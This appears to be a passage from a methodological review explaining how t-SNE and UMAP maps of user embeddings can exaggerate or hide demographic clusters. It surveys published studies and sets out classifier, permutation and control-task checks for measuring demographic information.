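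t-SNE also hides extreme outliers. On a large map, the gap between one point and all the others can be at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest of the map, however extreme that point is in the data. In practice the gap was rarely more than a fifth of that width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the ordinary cases, while PCA kept most of them apart. A small demographic group with very unusual tastes could likewise end up inside a larger group's island, and a reader would wrongly conclude that its members were typical users.

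### Differences that the map misses

Yang and colleagues found five datasets in which t-SNE failed to show known clusters. In one, 58,000 measurements from a space shuttle fall into three large and four small classes, but t-SNE drew them as a single diamond full of small fragments. On the three smallest datasets, they tried perplexities from 10 to 150 and two other ways of minimising *C*, the mismatch between the data's probabilities and the map's, but neither helped. A different method showed the clusters clearly even though its maps had a higher *C*, so the map with the lowest *C* is not always the most informative.

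A demographic difference is especially easy to miss if it affects only a small part of the embedding. Suppose each embedding has 100 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each gender, and the women's average is 2 higher than the men's on just one of them. With equal numbers of women and men, a classifier using that number would be right for 84 per cent of users. But the average squared distance is 200 between two women and 204 between a woman and a man, and individual pairs vary around these averages by about 28, far more than the difference of 4. The silhouette score would be about 0.01, and the colours on the map would look mixed.

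Some errors are unavoidable with any method. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, treat a dataset as a network that links each point to its neighbours, and ask whether a map can keep linked points close and unlinked points apart. If a user has six neighbours, none of whom are neighbours of each other, a flat map must misplace at least one of the six, because at most five points can lie within a given distance of the user and still be more than that distance from one another.

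Snoeck and colleagues prove that for almost all networks of *n* points, the number of dimensions needed to map them grows in proportion to log *n*, even if the map is allowed to place some unlinked points closer together than some linked ones. Clear clusters in the data don't remove the problem in general, although a network of separate, fully connected groups is easy to draw. "Almost all" counts every possible network equally, but real users don't form random networks. The theorem implies that a large map will almost certainly distort some neighbourhoods, but it can't be used to predict how much or where a particular map will be distorted.

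*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) studies the map with the lowest possible *C*. If all users are equally far apart, that map puts everyone in exactly the same place. If users are random points on a high-dimensional sphere, it puts nearly all of them in a tiny area, at least when the kernel width is fixed. This need not contradict the guarantee of Arora and colleagues, which concerns the map just after early exaggeration. The software also usually stops at a local minimum, which may not have the lowest possible *C*. Li and Mossel's experiments suggest that both results can hold at once. The map is very small, and zooming in shows the main groups apart, but within each group many points lie next to others that were not close to them in the original data.

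### The argument over whether the maps are useful

The sharpest dispute about these maps is in single-cell genomics, where biologists measure which genes are active in individual cells and plot the cells with t-SNE or UMAP. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the full data. The paper's measure of disagreement runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with no cells in common, and the average was consistently above 0.7. Two lists that score 0.7 share about 14 of their 30 cells.

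Another of their tests is close to a demographic check. They took mouse embryo cells grown inside and outside the uterus and measured what share of each cell's neighbours came from the same condition. After one way of scaling the data, the two kinds of cell were well mixed in the full data but looked more separate on the UMAP map. After another way of scaling, many cells were completely unmixed in the full data but looked well mixed on the map. A map coloured by gender could also make groups look more separate or more mixed than they are.

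Chari and Pachter also built a tool that forces data into any chosen shape, such as an elephant. The elephant map matched or outperformed t-SNE and UMAP on two measures of how well a map preserves distances between and within cell types. They concluded that maps like t-SNE and UMAP are counterproductive even for exploring data.

In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (2024), Lause, Berens and Kobak reproduced those scores but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They tested how well a cell's type could be predicted from its neighbours on the map. The predictions were more than 90 per cent accurate with t-SNE and UMAP, and less than 62 per cent accurate with PCA and the elephant. But fewer than 40 per cent of each cell's ten nearest neighbours in the full data were still among its nearest neighbours on the map, so the maps had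 replaced most exact neighbours with other cells of the same type.

The silhouette score was also much higher on these maps than in the full data. Lause and colleagues take this as a sign that distances in high-dimensional data obscure real groups, and that a good map shouldn't preserve those distances. Bergam and colleagues see the same kind of gap as exaggeration. Which view is right depends on the question. A biologist who wants to know which cell types exist may benefit from the extra separation, but it misleads anyone who wants to know how different women's and men's embeddings are.

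The 90 per cent figure is also a poor guide to what a map would show about gender. Earlier studies had found the cell types by clustering the cells, so the types were bound to match groups in the data. Lause and colleagues checked for this with simulated cells of known type and reached the same conclusion, but those types were also distinct groups. Users' genders don't come from clustering their embeddings, and users of the same gender may be spread across the main groups.

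The two sides agree that the maps distort distances and that nobody should use them for quantitative analysis, but they disagree about whether the maps are useful for exploration. de Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak, argue that the maps help researchers notice things they were not looking for, such as duplicated samples, wrong labels and unexpected groups. This argument is weaker for a demographic check, because the researcher already knows what to look for and can test the full embeddings directly.

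### The All of Us map

*Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program*, published in *Nature* in February 2024, described the release of 245,388 genomes by an American health research programme that aims to enrol at least a million people. The paper included two UMAP maps, one coloured by the participants' self-described race and the other by ethnicity. The colours largely matched distinct clusters.

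Geneticists objected within days. In Kozlov's *'All of Us' genetics chart stirs unease over controversial depiction of race* (2024), Ewan Birney of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory warned that many people would take such figures as evidence that race and ethnicity align closely with genetics. *Genetic drivers of heterogeneity* (2024) quotes Birney calling the distinctness of the clusters "an artefact/feature of UMAP". Alexander Bick, a co-author of the All of Us paper, acknowledged that the figure "fell short of our intended goal" but defended the analysis. Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024) reports that people did circulate a UMAP figure online to support spurious claims about "genetic racial groups".

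UMAP positioned people on the map without using their labels, so the match between colours and clusters reflects a real association between how people describe themselves and where their ancestors lived. But the empty space between clusters is not evidence of a natural boundary, because UMAP may have created it by placing people with mixed ancestry inside one cluster.

A third panel in the same figure showed each person's ancestry as a mixture of up to six sources, which gives a much more gradual picture. According to Live Science's *People's racial and ethnic identities don't reflect their genetic ancestry*, a later analysis of the programme's data also found gradients of variation that cut across racial and ethnic categories, and more genetic variation within the groups than between them.

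The colouring may have added to the impression of clear boundaries. The figure's key lists 125,843 people as White and 237 as Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander, a ratio of about 530 to 1. At that ratio, if all dots are the same size, the smaller group is almost impossible to see unless its members sit close together.

### Errors that come from the colours

Even if every position on a map were right, the colours could still mislead, because dots drawn later cover earlier ones. Suppose 72 per cent of users are men, gender has nothing to do with position, and three dots overlap at every spot so that only the top one is visible. If the program draws the dots in random order, a woman's dot will be visible at 28 per cent of the spots, which matches women's share of users. If it draws the men last, the figure falls to 2 per cent, because a woman's dot is visible only where all three dots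 belong to women. If it draws the women last, the figure rises to 63 per cent. Smaller or more transparent dots reduce the problem.

When one group is much larger than the other, a map will also have patches of one colour by chance, so these patches alone are little evidence that the embeddings reflect gender. If 72 per cent of users are men, about one in 27 patches of ten users will be entirely male even if gender has no effect on the embeddings. A map of 6,000 users can be divided into 600 patches of ten, of which about 22 would be all male. With equal numbers of men and women, the expected number of all-male patches is less than one.

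Age causes a different problem because it is continuous. If a researcher colours users in ten-year bands, a 29-year-old and a 30-year-old get different colours, while a 30-year-old and a 39-year-old get the same one. A gradual change across the map can then look like separate groups. Moving the band limits can also move the apparent boundaries, which gives the researcher another way to find a pattern. De Bodt and colleagues recommend a continuous colour scale on which equal differences in the data look equally large. Many rainbow scales do not do this because their colours change much more abruptly in some parts of the scale than in others.

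Finally, a researcher who colours one map by many attributes may be tempted to publish only the best-looking picture. This creates the same problem as choosing among runs by how well they separate women from men, which the previous section described. If ten attributes are unrelated to the embeddings and to one another, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking clustered, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will. Readers can allow for this only if the researcher reports every attribute and setting tried, including those that showed no clusters.

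## What maps coloured by gender, age and region have found

Published maps of people often show clear clusters by gender and region, while ethnicity, age and income are harder to see. Several of the studies behind these maps also trained a classifier or calculated a statistic, so readers can compare the map with those results. Classifiers were usually accurate when clusters were visible, but they also predicted some attributes that showed no clear pattern on the map.

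Most of the people on these maps are online posters, speakers in videos, survey respondents or workers paid to label text, rather than customers of a recommender system. The procedure and its weaknesses are the same for every group.

### Clear clusters of women and men

The clearest social media example is from Reddit. In *Author2Vec*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognise which of 10,522 users had written a set of posts, and used the 768 numbers from one of its internal layers as the user embedding. They computed embeddings for 4,802 other users (4,073 men and 729 women) who had stated their gender on a forum where people post selfies for strangers to rate. On a t-SNE map of these embeddings, the women formed three clear clusters.

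Women make up only 15 per cent of the sample, so all-male patches could easily arise by chance. A patch of ten women would arise by chance only about once in 150 million patches. Clusters of the smaller group are therefore much stronger evidence than clusters of the larger one.

A classifier trained to predict gender from the full embeddings supported what the map showed. Wu and colleagues report a weighted F1 of 0.933 when the classifier learned from nine tenths of the users, and 0.897 when it learned from only one tenth, about 480 people. The F1 for women combines the share of women the classifier finds with the share of its "woman" predictions that are right. The weighted F1 averages the scores for women and men in proportion to their numbers.

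These scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that always predicted "man" would score 0.78. The weighting can also hide poor results for women. F1 scores of 0.94 for men and 0.66 for women would give a weighted average of about 0.897. Balanced accuracy would have avoided both problems.

Some of the posts used to make the Reddit embeddings may also have stated the person's gender. Wu and colleagues took the gender labels from posts in which people gave their age and gender, and made the embeddings from up to 500 recent posts by the same people. They dropped very short posts, which probably removed many of these statements, but they don't describe any step to remove the rest. In a separate test on depression, they did remove posts that mentioned the condition. The embeddings clearly encode gender, but it is uncertain how much of that comes from people describing themselves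 rather than from their ordinary writing.

Groups can look clearly separated on a map even when a classifier distinguishes them with only modest accuracy. In the depression test, Wu and colleagues saw "a clear polarization" between 3,000 depressed users and 3,000 others, but their best classifier reached an F1 of only 0.72, where guessing would give about 0.5.

In *On Learning Associations of Faces and Voices*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2018) trained one network on face images and another on voice recordings, so that a person's face and voice would get similar 128-number embeddings. The training data covered 1,001 celebrities and included no demographic labels. When they mapped 1,000 clips of 250 other celebrities with t-SNE, gender formed the clearest clusters for both faces and voices. Age was also visible, especially on the map of faces, where it increased from bottom to top while women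 and men separated from left to right.

Linear classifiers confirmed the gender clusters. Their mean average precision, which measures how consistently a classifier ranks members of a group above everyone else, was 99.4 per cent for faces and 90.4 per cent for voices. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent in this test.

Given a voice and two faces, the networks chose the face that matched the voice 78 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 63 per cent when both faces belonged to people of the same gender, but only to 76 per cent when both people had the same ethnicity. Gender was more useful than ethnicity for this task, and it dominated the map.

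### Attributes that the map missed

Kim and colleagues found no clear clusters by ethnicity or first language on the maps of faces and voices, only small scattered patches of colour. Some patches may each be clips of a single person, since clips of the same person tend to group together and each celebrity contributed about four on average.

The maps alone could not show whether a lack of clusters meant that the embeddings lacked demographic information. For faces, the lack of clusters was misleading, because linear classifiers identified Black celebrities from the embeddings with a mean average precision of 84.6 per cent, Asian and Pacific Islander celebrities with 82.5 per cent, Hispanic celebrities with 74 per cent and white celebrities with 72 per cent. For voices, it was partly right, because the classifier for whether English was a person's first language scored 53.9 per cent on the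 embeddings, which Kim and colleagues treat as no better than chance.

The scores for ethnicity probably overstate how well the classifiers would work on people they had not seen before. The classifier for American Indians scored 84.5 per cent, but the test set contains only one American Indian celebrity, so it can only have learned to recognise that person. There were 10 Asian and Pacific Islander celebrities and 19 Black ones, and the classifiers for these groups may also have relied partly on recognising individuals. Kim and colleagues were still right to warn that embeddings may encode information even when they show no clusters.

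Age and income can also be hard to see because they may be spread thinly over many answers or habits. Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, tested this with 22 questions about ethics and morals from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. They withheld each respondent's age, made several kinds of map from the answers and measured how well positions on each map lined up with age. They did the same for age, income and capital gains in 27,024 American census records, after removing the columns most strongly correlated with each attribute.

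Their own method uses a self-organising map, a grid of units that each hold an invented set of answers called a prototype. Training takes one person at a time, finds the unit whose prototype *w* is closest to that person's answers *x*, and moves that prototype and its neighbours on the grid towards them:

new *w* = old *w* + η*h*(*x* − old *w*)

Here η is the size of the step, and *h* is largest at the winning unit and shrinks with distance on the grid, so neighbouring units end up with similar prototypes. Each person gets the two grid coordinates of the closest unit and a third number, the distance between the person's answers and that unit's prototype. Bingham and colleagues used this distance as their measure.

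The table gives the absolute values of rank correlations, which range from 0 when two orderings are unrelated to 1 when they are identical or exactly reversed. For the other methods, it shows the better of the results for a single axis and for the best straight line in any direction.

| Withheld attribute | Self-organising map | t-SNE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, Canada | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.44 (PCA) |
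| Age, Germany | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.42 (PCA) |
| Age, Romania | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.17 (PCA) |
| Age, China | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.30 (PCA) |
| Age, United States | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.34 (UMAP) |
| Age, census | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.36 (PCA) |
| Income, census | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.28 (PCA) |
| Capital gains, census | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.40 (autoencoder) |

*SOMnibus*, an earlier account of the work, also reported the figure of 0.85, with PCA and UMAP typically below 0.23. The longer paper searches over all directions, which is fairer to methods like t-SNE, whose axes have no meaning.

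A t-SNE map with a low correlation may still look unevenly mixed. The correlation measures steady change along a straight line, and t-SNE can break a group into separate islands, as it did with the women on Reddit. Three islands of older people at different edges of a map could give a correlation near zero but be obvious once the points were coloured by age.

The result for Canada is surprising because PCA could have kept all the information in the answers. The 22 answers have only 22 dimensions, and Bingham and colleagues tried PCA with up to 50 and kept the best result. The best straight line still reached only 0.44. This weakens their explanation for the gap, which is that PCA throws away weak signals when it reduces the number of dimensions. If the figure of 0.85 is right, most of the information about age must lie in complicated combinations of answers. The obvious way to check would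 be to train a non-linear classifier on the answers themselves, but the comparison doesn't include one.

### When region hides everything else

*Conditional t-SNE* (Kang, García García and colleagues, 2019) mapped the embeddings of 500,000 randomly sampled American Facebook users. Facebook had built these embeddings, of 128 numbers each, to improve its recommendations, using only the pages and groups each person followed. The t-SNE map had many distinct clusters, and most consisted largely of people from the same part of the country.

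Kang and colleagues selected clusters by eye, trained a logistic regression to distinguish each one from the rest of the users, and looked at which characteristic contributed most. It was usually the user's state, which is unsurprising because many Facebook pages and groups are about local places. Starting with the clusters, rather than with a map coloured by region, can reveal attributes that nobody thought to check.

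Regional clusters are of little use to someone who wants to know which interests the embeddings capture, so Kang and colleagues changed t-SNE to discount what they already knew. Ordinary t-SNE tries to match the data's neighbour probabilities *p* with the map's similarities *q*. Conditional t-SNE replaces each *q* with

*r*ᵢⱼ = α*q*ᵢⱼ / *O* for two users from the same region

*r*ᵢⱼ = β*q*ᵢⱼ / *O* for two users from different regions

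where α is greater than 1, β is less than 1, and *O* makes all the values add up to 1. The two weights are linked. If *s* is the share of pairs who come from the same region, then α*s* + β(1 − *s*) = 1. With four regions of equal size, about a quarter of pairs match, so setting β to 0.01, which Kang and colleagues recommend, makes α about 4. At the same distance on the map, two users from the same region then count as almost 400 times as similar as two from different regions. The program can match the data without placing people from the same region together, which leaves room for other patterns.

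On the new Facebook map, most users formed one large mass with the regions mixed. Some small clusters surrounded it, including one of people who followed pages about horse riding. These people had been scattered across the original map. Another cluster, of people interested in Indian culture, was visible on both maps.

Two other tests support the idea that a dominant pattern can hide a weaker one. Kang and colleagues built an artificial dataset with five groups in some dimensions and four unrelated groups in others. The t-SNE map mainly showed the first five groups, and the other four became clear only after conditional t-SNE discounted those five. In a sample of 1,000 people from census data, discounting ethnicity made the gender clusters more distinct, according to a score based on how often neighbours on the map had the same gender. Discounting gender on the map of faces might therefore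 make ethnicity easier to see.

The evidence from Facebook is weaker than the evidence from these tests because Kang and colleagues judged the Facebook maps only by eye and gave no figure for how uniform the regional clusters were. The method also changes only the map and leaves all the information about region in the full embeddings, so a classifier might still be able to predict region even when a conditional map shows no regional clusters.

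### A map with no visible demographic pattern

Shin, Lee and Kang (2024), in *Learning Design Preferences through Design Feature Extraction and Weighted Ensemble*, found no visible link between demographics and taste in car wheels. They trained a separate model for each of 297 Americans who had ranked pictures of wheels in a survey, and used it to predict how much that person would like 1,143 wheel images. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data, then reduced these predictions to ten numbers per person. On the t-SNE map, ten groups of people with similar tastes looked fairly distinct. But when they coloured the same map by gender, age group and whether people lived in a city, suburb, small town or farming area, they found no particular relationship.

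They then averaged the predicted preferences within each demographic group and found some differences. Women liked branched and ornate wheels more than men did, while men preferred simpler wheels with larger openings. The youngest respondents favoured patterned designs with small openings. These differences could be real but too small to see on a map.

The differences between the averages could also be noise. Shin and colleagues report no significance test, and they did not train a classifier to predict gender, age or region. Only nine respondents were in the youngest group and eight lived in farming areas, too few for either group to form much of a cluster. The embeddings were also rough, since even the best preference model predicted which of two wheels a person would choose only 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The study therefore provides equally weak evidence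 that taste in wheels is unrelated to demographics and that the differences between the averages matter.

### Clusters that researchers described afterwards

Some researchers look for clusters first and then ask who is in them. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this with annotators, people who label text to create training data. In one of their datasets, 1,481 annotators rated the sentiment of sentences on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The model learned a vector for each of the five labels, and an annotator's embedding was the average of the vectors for the labels that person had used. The researchers saw clusters on a t-SNE map, chose by eye to use five groups, and divided the annotators among them with a standard clustering method.

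They report that the typical demographic features varied considerably between the groups, and conclude that the embeddings "can be grounded in actual demographic features". The way they chose those features makes this conclusion doubtful. To stop large categories from dominating, they weighted each person by the total number of annotators divided by the number in that person's category. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 annotators are over 100 and 400 are in their fifties. Each centenarian then counts as 500, and each person in their fifties as 2.5. A cluster of one centenarian and 199 people in their fifties would be labelled as typically over 100.

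Deng and colleagues profile one of their five clusters as rural, over 100 years old, non-binary, somewhat conservative and without a high-school diploma. They point out that these features need not belong to the same person, but they report no test of whether the clusters differ demographically by more than chance, so the profile may reflect chance. A simpler explanation is that a cluster may just contain people who avoid extreme ratings, since two people who use the five labels in the same proportions get the same embedding.

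*The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas* (Li, Peris and colleagues, 2023) uses richer data to study clusters of opinion. Li and colleagues took the answers of 18,339 Americans to 1,476 survey questions and factorised them in the same way as the Netflix ratings, with questions in place of films. This gave each respondent an embedding of 16 numbers. They then looked for clusters in the full embedding instead of on a map, which avoids the distortions of t-SNE, and settled on six clusters.

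The clusters differed in party, race and education. Two leaned Republican and four leaned Democratic. One was mostly Black and Hispanic, and the other five were mostly white. But each cluster included a mix of demographic groups, and people in similar groups did not always agree. In one Republican-leaning cluster, 73 per cent called admitting more legal immigrants a lower priority, while 99 per cent in the other called it a top priority. Demographics and opinions were clearly related, but someone who knew only a respondent's party could easily have guessed the wrong cluster.

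### When demographics go into the model

Clusters are much less informative if the model received the demographic attributes as inputs. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) built such a model to predict whether a given annotator would label a text as hate speech. It turns the annotator's attributes, including gender, age group, race, education and political ideology, into an embedding. Training pulls together the embeddings of annotators who gave the same text the same label and pushes apart those of annotators who disagreed.

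Two annotators with identical attributes get identical embeddings, however differently they label texts. Some demographic clustering therefore follows from how the embeddings are made, and it isn't evidence that people's behaviour reveals their demographics. The distances between embeddings may still show which attributes helped the model predict labels.

Zhang and Çöltekin mapped 2,316 annotators with UMAP and saw a noticeable separation by race. They also calculated what share of each annotator's 50 nearest neighbours in the full embedding had the same attribute, such as race or education, and divided it by the share expected if annotators were placed at random. Race scored far lower than education on this measure.

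| Attribute | Neighbours with the same attribute | Expected by chance | Ratio | Share of possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 63.1% | 24.4% | 2.59 | 51% |
| Age group | 46.6% | 23.2% | 2.02 | 30% |
| Gender | 82.7% | 50.3% | 1.65 | 65% |
| Race | 82.7% | 68.5% | 1.21 | 45% |

The ratio understates clustering for attributes on which most people are alike. Because 68.5 per cent of neighbours would have the same race by chance, the ratio for race could not exceed 1.46 even if every neighbour matched. For education, it could reach 4.1. The last column, which is not in the paper, corrects for this by dividing the actual increase over chance by the largest possible increase. Gender then scores highest and race comes close to education, so the visible separation by race was less misleading than its ratio of 1.21 suggests.

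The table below sets each picture beside the other evidence from the same study.

| Attribute | Sample | Picture | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 4,802 Reddit users (Wu and colleagues) | Three clusters of women | Weighted F1 of 0.933, against 0.78 for always answering "man" |
| Gender | Faces and voices of 250 celebrities (Kim and colleagues) | Clear clusters | Mean average precision of 99.4% for faces and 90.4% for voices |
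| Ethnicity | Faces of the same celebrities | Small scattered patches | 72% to 85% for the four largest named groups |
| First language | Voices of the same celebrities | No clear clusters | 53.9%, close to chance |
| Age | 4,018 Canadian survey respondents (Bingham and colleagues) | Correlation of at most 0.27 on t-SNE maps | 0.85 on a self-organising map; no classifier |
| Region | 500,000 Facebook users (Kang and colleagues) | Most clusters regional | State contributed most to telling clusters apart; no accuracy given |
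| Gender, age, home area | 297 people who ranked wheels (Shin and colleagues) | No visible pattern | Some differences between group averages; no significance test |
| Seven attributes, including age and gender | 1,481 annotators (Deng and colleagues) | Five clusters | Typical features weighted towards rare categories; no significance test |
| Party, race, education | 18,339 survey respondents (Li and colleagues) | No map; six clusters in the full embedding | Clusters differed, but each was mixed |
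| Race, as an input | 2,316 annotators (Zhang and Çöltekin) | Noticeable separation | 82.7% of neighbours of the same race, against 68.5% by chance |

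## Measuring demographic information in the full embedding

Researchers can measure demographic information in the full embedding, without a map. They can test whether users of the same gender, age or region form clusters, or whether a classifier can predict these attributes. The two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same embeddings, because groups can be easy to predict without forming clusters.

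### Easy to predict without forming clusters

Suppose a platform has equal numbers of women and men and represents each user with 64 numbers. Within each gender, every number varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 1. The women's average is 0.25 higher than the men's for each number.

Guessing "woman" whenever one particular number in the embedding is above the midpoint between the women's and men's averages is right 55 per cent of the time. Adding up all 64 numbers gives a much better guess. The women's total is 64 × 0.25 = 16 higher on average, and totals within each gender have a standard deviation of √64 = 8. The two averages are therefore two standard deviations apart, so guessing from the total is right for 84 per cent of users, the most any classifier can achieve on these data.

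Distances between users barely reflect this difference. The average squared distance is 2 × 64 = 128 between two women and 128 + 64 × 0.25² = 132 between a woman and a man. Typical distances are 11.3 and 11.5, so the silhouette score, which compares them, is only about 0.015. A classifier can add up the 64 small differences so that most of the other variation cancels out, but a distance includes all the variation unrelated to gender.

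### Comparing clusters and neighbours with groups

The adjusted Rand index measures how well two ways of dividing the same users agree, such as clusters found by an algorithm and age groups. It considers every possible pair of users:

Index = (*S* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*)

*S* is the number of pairs who share both a cluster and an age group, and *E* is the number expected by chance. *M* is the average of the number of pairs who share a cluster and the number who share an age group. The index is 1 if the clusters and age groups divide the users identically, and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance.

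K-means, a common clustering method, divides users among a chosen number of centres. With two centres and enough users from the 64-number example, it would split them roughly by gender. About 84 per cent would be in the cluster that matched their gender, which gives an index of 0.47.

Now suppose that half of the women and half of the men are parents, and that parents average 1 higher than other users on 32 of the numbers and 1 lower on the other 32. K-means would then separate parents from other users, because the distance between those two groups' averages is four times the distance between women's and men's. The index for gender would fall to about zero. But the parents' higher and lower numbers cancel out in the total, so someone could still use the total to guess gender correctly for 84 per cent of users. A low index may therefore only mean that the clusters mainly reflect some other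 difference between users.

Another method is to count how many of each user's nearest neighbours in the full embedding share the user's attribute, as Zhang and Çöltekin did for annotators. This doesn't require clusters, but the level expected by chance depends on group sizes. If 72 per cent of users are men, two random users have the same gender with probability 0.72² + 0.28², or about 60 per cent. By chance, a man would share his gender with 72 per cent of his neighbours, and a woman with only 28 per cent of hers.

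Reporting the groups separately prevents the larger one from hiding a pattern in the smaller one. Suppose 40 per cent of women's neighbours are women, well above the expected 28 per cent, and 77 per cent of men's neighbours are men. The overall share would be about 67 per cent, which doesn't look much higher than the expected 60 per cent.

### The fast-fashion study

Rawat (2026), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Heterogeneous Consumer Aesthetics in Fast Fashion*, trained a model on 8.8 million H&M purchases in the Netherlands, which gave each customer an embedding of 64 numbers. The adjusted Rand index between clusters of customers and age segments was 0.047. From this low agreement, Rawat concludes that the model captures purchase behaviour "orthogonal to observed demographics".

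The embeddings may still contain information about age despite the low index. Age was an input to the network that produced them, along with postal code and purchase history. Training could have discarded it, but other results suggest that it didn't. Rawat averaged the embeddings of younger and older customers separately, then used the model to predict dress preferences from each average. The predictions differed visibly, so the two averages must have been different. Rawat also describes one of the clusters as "a young cohort".

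The index also could not have been very high. Elsewhere in the paper, Rawat compares ten clusters of dress buyers with three age segments. Even if the ten clusters were equal in size and each contained customers from only one segment, the index would be only about 0.35, because many people in the same segment would be in different clusters.

Rawat also extends the conclusion to income, although the customer data listed in the paper do not include income. A direct test for age would be to train a classifier to predict it from the 64 numbers, preferably after retraining the model without age as an input.

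The study better supports a narrower claim, that customers of similar ages can behave differently. Two clusters with average ages of 35 and 38 switched between dresses differently when prices changed. During the Covid lockdown, changes in dress purchases varied 1.8 times as much across the ten clusters as across the three age segments. That comparison favours the clusters, since ten groups will usually show a wider range than three. In the other five product categories, the ratio was between 0.5 and 1.7.

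### Probes and how to score them

Probes can be linear or non-linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In the 64-number example, the best probe is linear and all its weights are equal.

A non-linear probe, such as a small neural network, can find patterns that no weighted sum captures. Suppose women and men have the same average on all 64 numbers, but each number has a standard deviation of 1 for women and 1.2 for men. A linear probe could do no better than chance. A probe that squared the numbers before adding them up would be right about 85 per cent of the time, because men's embeddings tend to lie farther from the centre.

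Accuracy alone is a poor score when one group is much larger than the others, because always guessing that group will often be right. *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (2018) predicted gender from MovieLens user vectors with 77.8 per cent accuracy and age group with 44.9 per cent. Always guessing the largest group would be right for 71.7 per cent of users on gender and 34.7 per cent on age, so the probe improved on that baseline more for age (10 points) than for gender (6 points). *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) used the films a system had recommended to each person instead of embeddings and reports a similar 76.4 per cent for gender, only about 5 points better than always guessing "man".

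A probe's plain accuracy can fall below that baseline even when it finds gender information. In *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to predict gender from the embeddings of another MovieLens recommender. Its plain accuracy was 69.2 per cent, worse than always guessing "man", but its balanced accuracy was 70.7 per cent, where chance is 50. These figures imply that it was right for about 67 per cent of men and 74 per cent of women. Escobedo and colleagues note that chance on balanced accuracy is one divided by the number of groups, so it would be about 14 per cent for seven age groups.

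The same paper has a picture of music listeners based on the output of a network trained to predict gender. Women and men form fairly separate clusters in it, but the training makes them look more separate than they are in the embeddings themselves. Balanced accuracy on the music data was 71.7 per cent.

Another common score is AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random woman a higher "woman" score than it gives a random man. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, and it doesn't depend on the threshold or the sizes of the groups. In the 64-number example, the AUC is 0.92 and the best accuracy is 84 per cent, so an AUC from one study isn't comparable with an accuracy from another.

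| Measure | Takes in | Gives out | In the 64-number example | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | Distances and groups | A number from −1 to 1 | About 0.015 | Small differences spread over many numbers |
| Adjusted Rand index | Clusters and groups | About 0 for chance, 1 for identical divisions | 0.47, or about 0 once parents differ from other users | Attributes that don't dominate the clusters |
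| Share of neighbours from the same group | Each user's nearest neighbours and groups | A percentage to compare with chance | A little over 60% for the 50 nearest of 10,000 users, against 50% by chance | Differences that unrelated variation hides |
| Linear probe | Embeddings and labels | Balanced accuracy or AUC | 84%, or an AUC of 0.92 | Patterns that no weighted sum captures |
| Non-linear probe | Embeddings and labels | Balanced accuracy or AUC | At most 84% | Patterns too complex to learn from the users available |

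A probe can give a weak result even when the embedding contains the demographic information. In the 64-number example, a simple probe that compared each user with the average woman and the average man would classify only about 78 per cent of new users correctly if those averages came from 50 women and 50 men.

### Testing on new users and shuffling labels

A probe should be tested on users who were not in its training data, because it can memorise the labels of those who were. A linear probe with 64 weights and a threshold can almost always fit any labels perfectly for up to 65 users, even random ones. With 130 users, it can fit half of all possible labellings.

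Ganhör and colleagues divided their users into five parts, using three for training, one for choosing settings and one for testing, and then rotated these roles. *Providing Previously Unseen Users Fair Recommendations Using Variational Autoencoders* (2023) also split its data by user, to test a recommender on people who were not in its training data. If a person has several embeddings, all of them should go on the same side of the split. For example, Kozaczuk and colleagues made a separate embedding for each six months of a customer's purchases. A probe trained on one of these embeddings and tested on another might recognise the customer.

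A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as good as the probe's. The researcher shuffles the gender labels among users, trains and tests the probe again, and repeats this many times. If *k* of *M* shuffled runs score at least as well as the real one, the *p*-value is (*k* + 1) / (*M* + 1). With 100 women and 100 men in the test set, accuracy of up to about 57 per cent could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 of each, even 51 per cent would be statistically significant, but the probe would still be little better than guessing for any individual.

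Differences between group averages need the same care. Even if women's and men's embeddings had the same distribution, the averages of 50 women and 50 men would be about 1.6 apart in 64 dimensions, close to the real distance of 2 in the example. Beattie and colleagues suggest drawing a direction from one group's average to the other's and testing whether women's and men's embeddings align with it differently. In small samples, researchers should run this test on users whose embeddings were not used to define the direction, because otherwise pure noise would easily pass.

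### Control tasks and shortcuts

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced another check for memorisation. The paper studied whether a language model's internal representations encode parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising individual words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

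| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network was barely more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about what the representations encode. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

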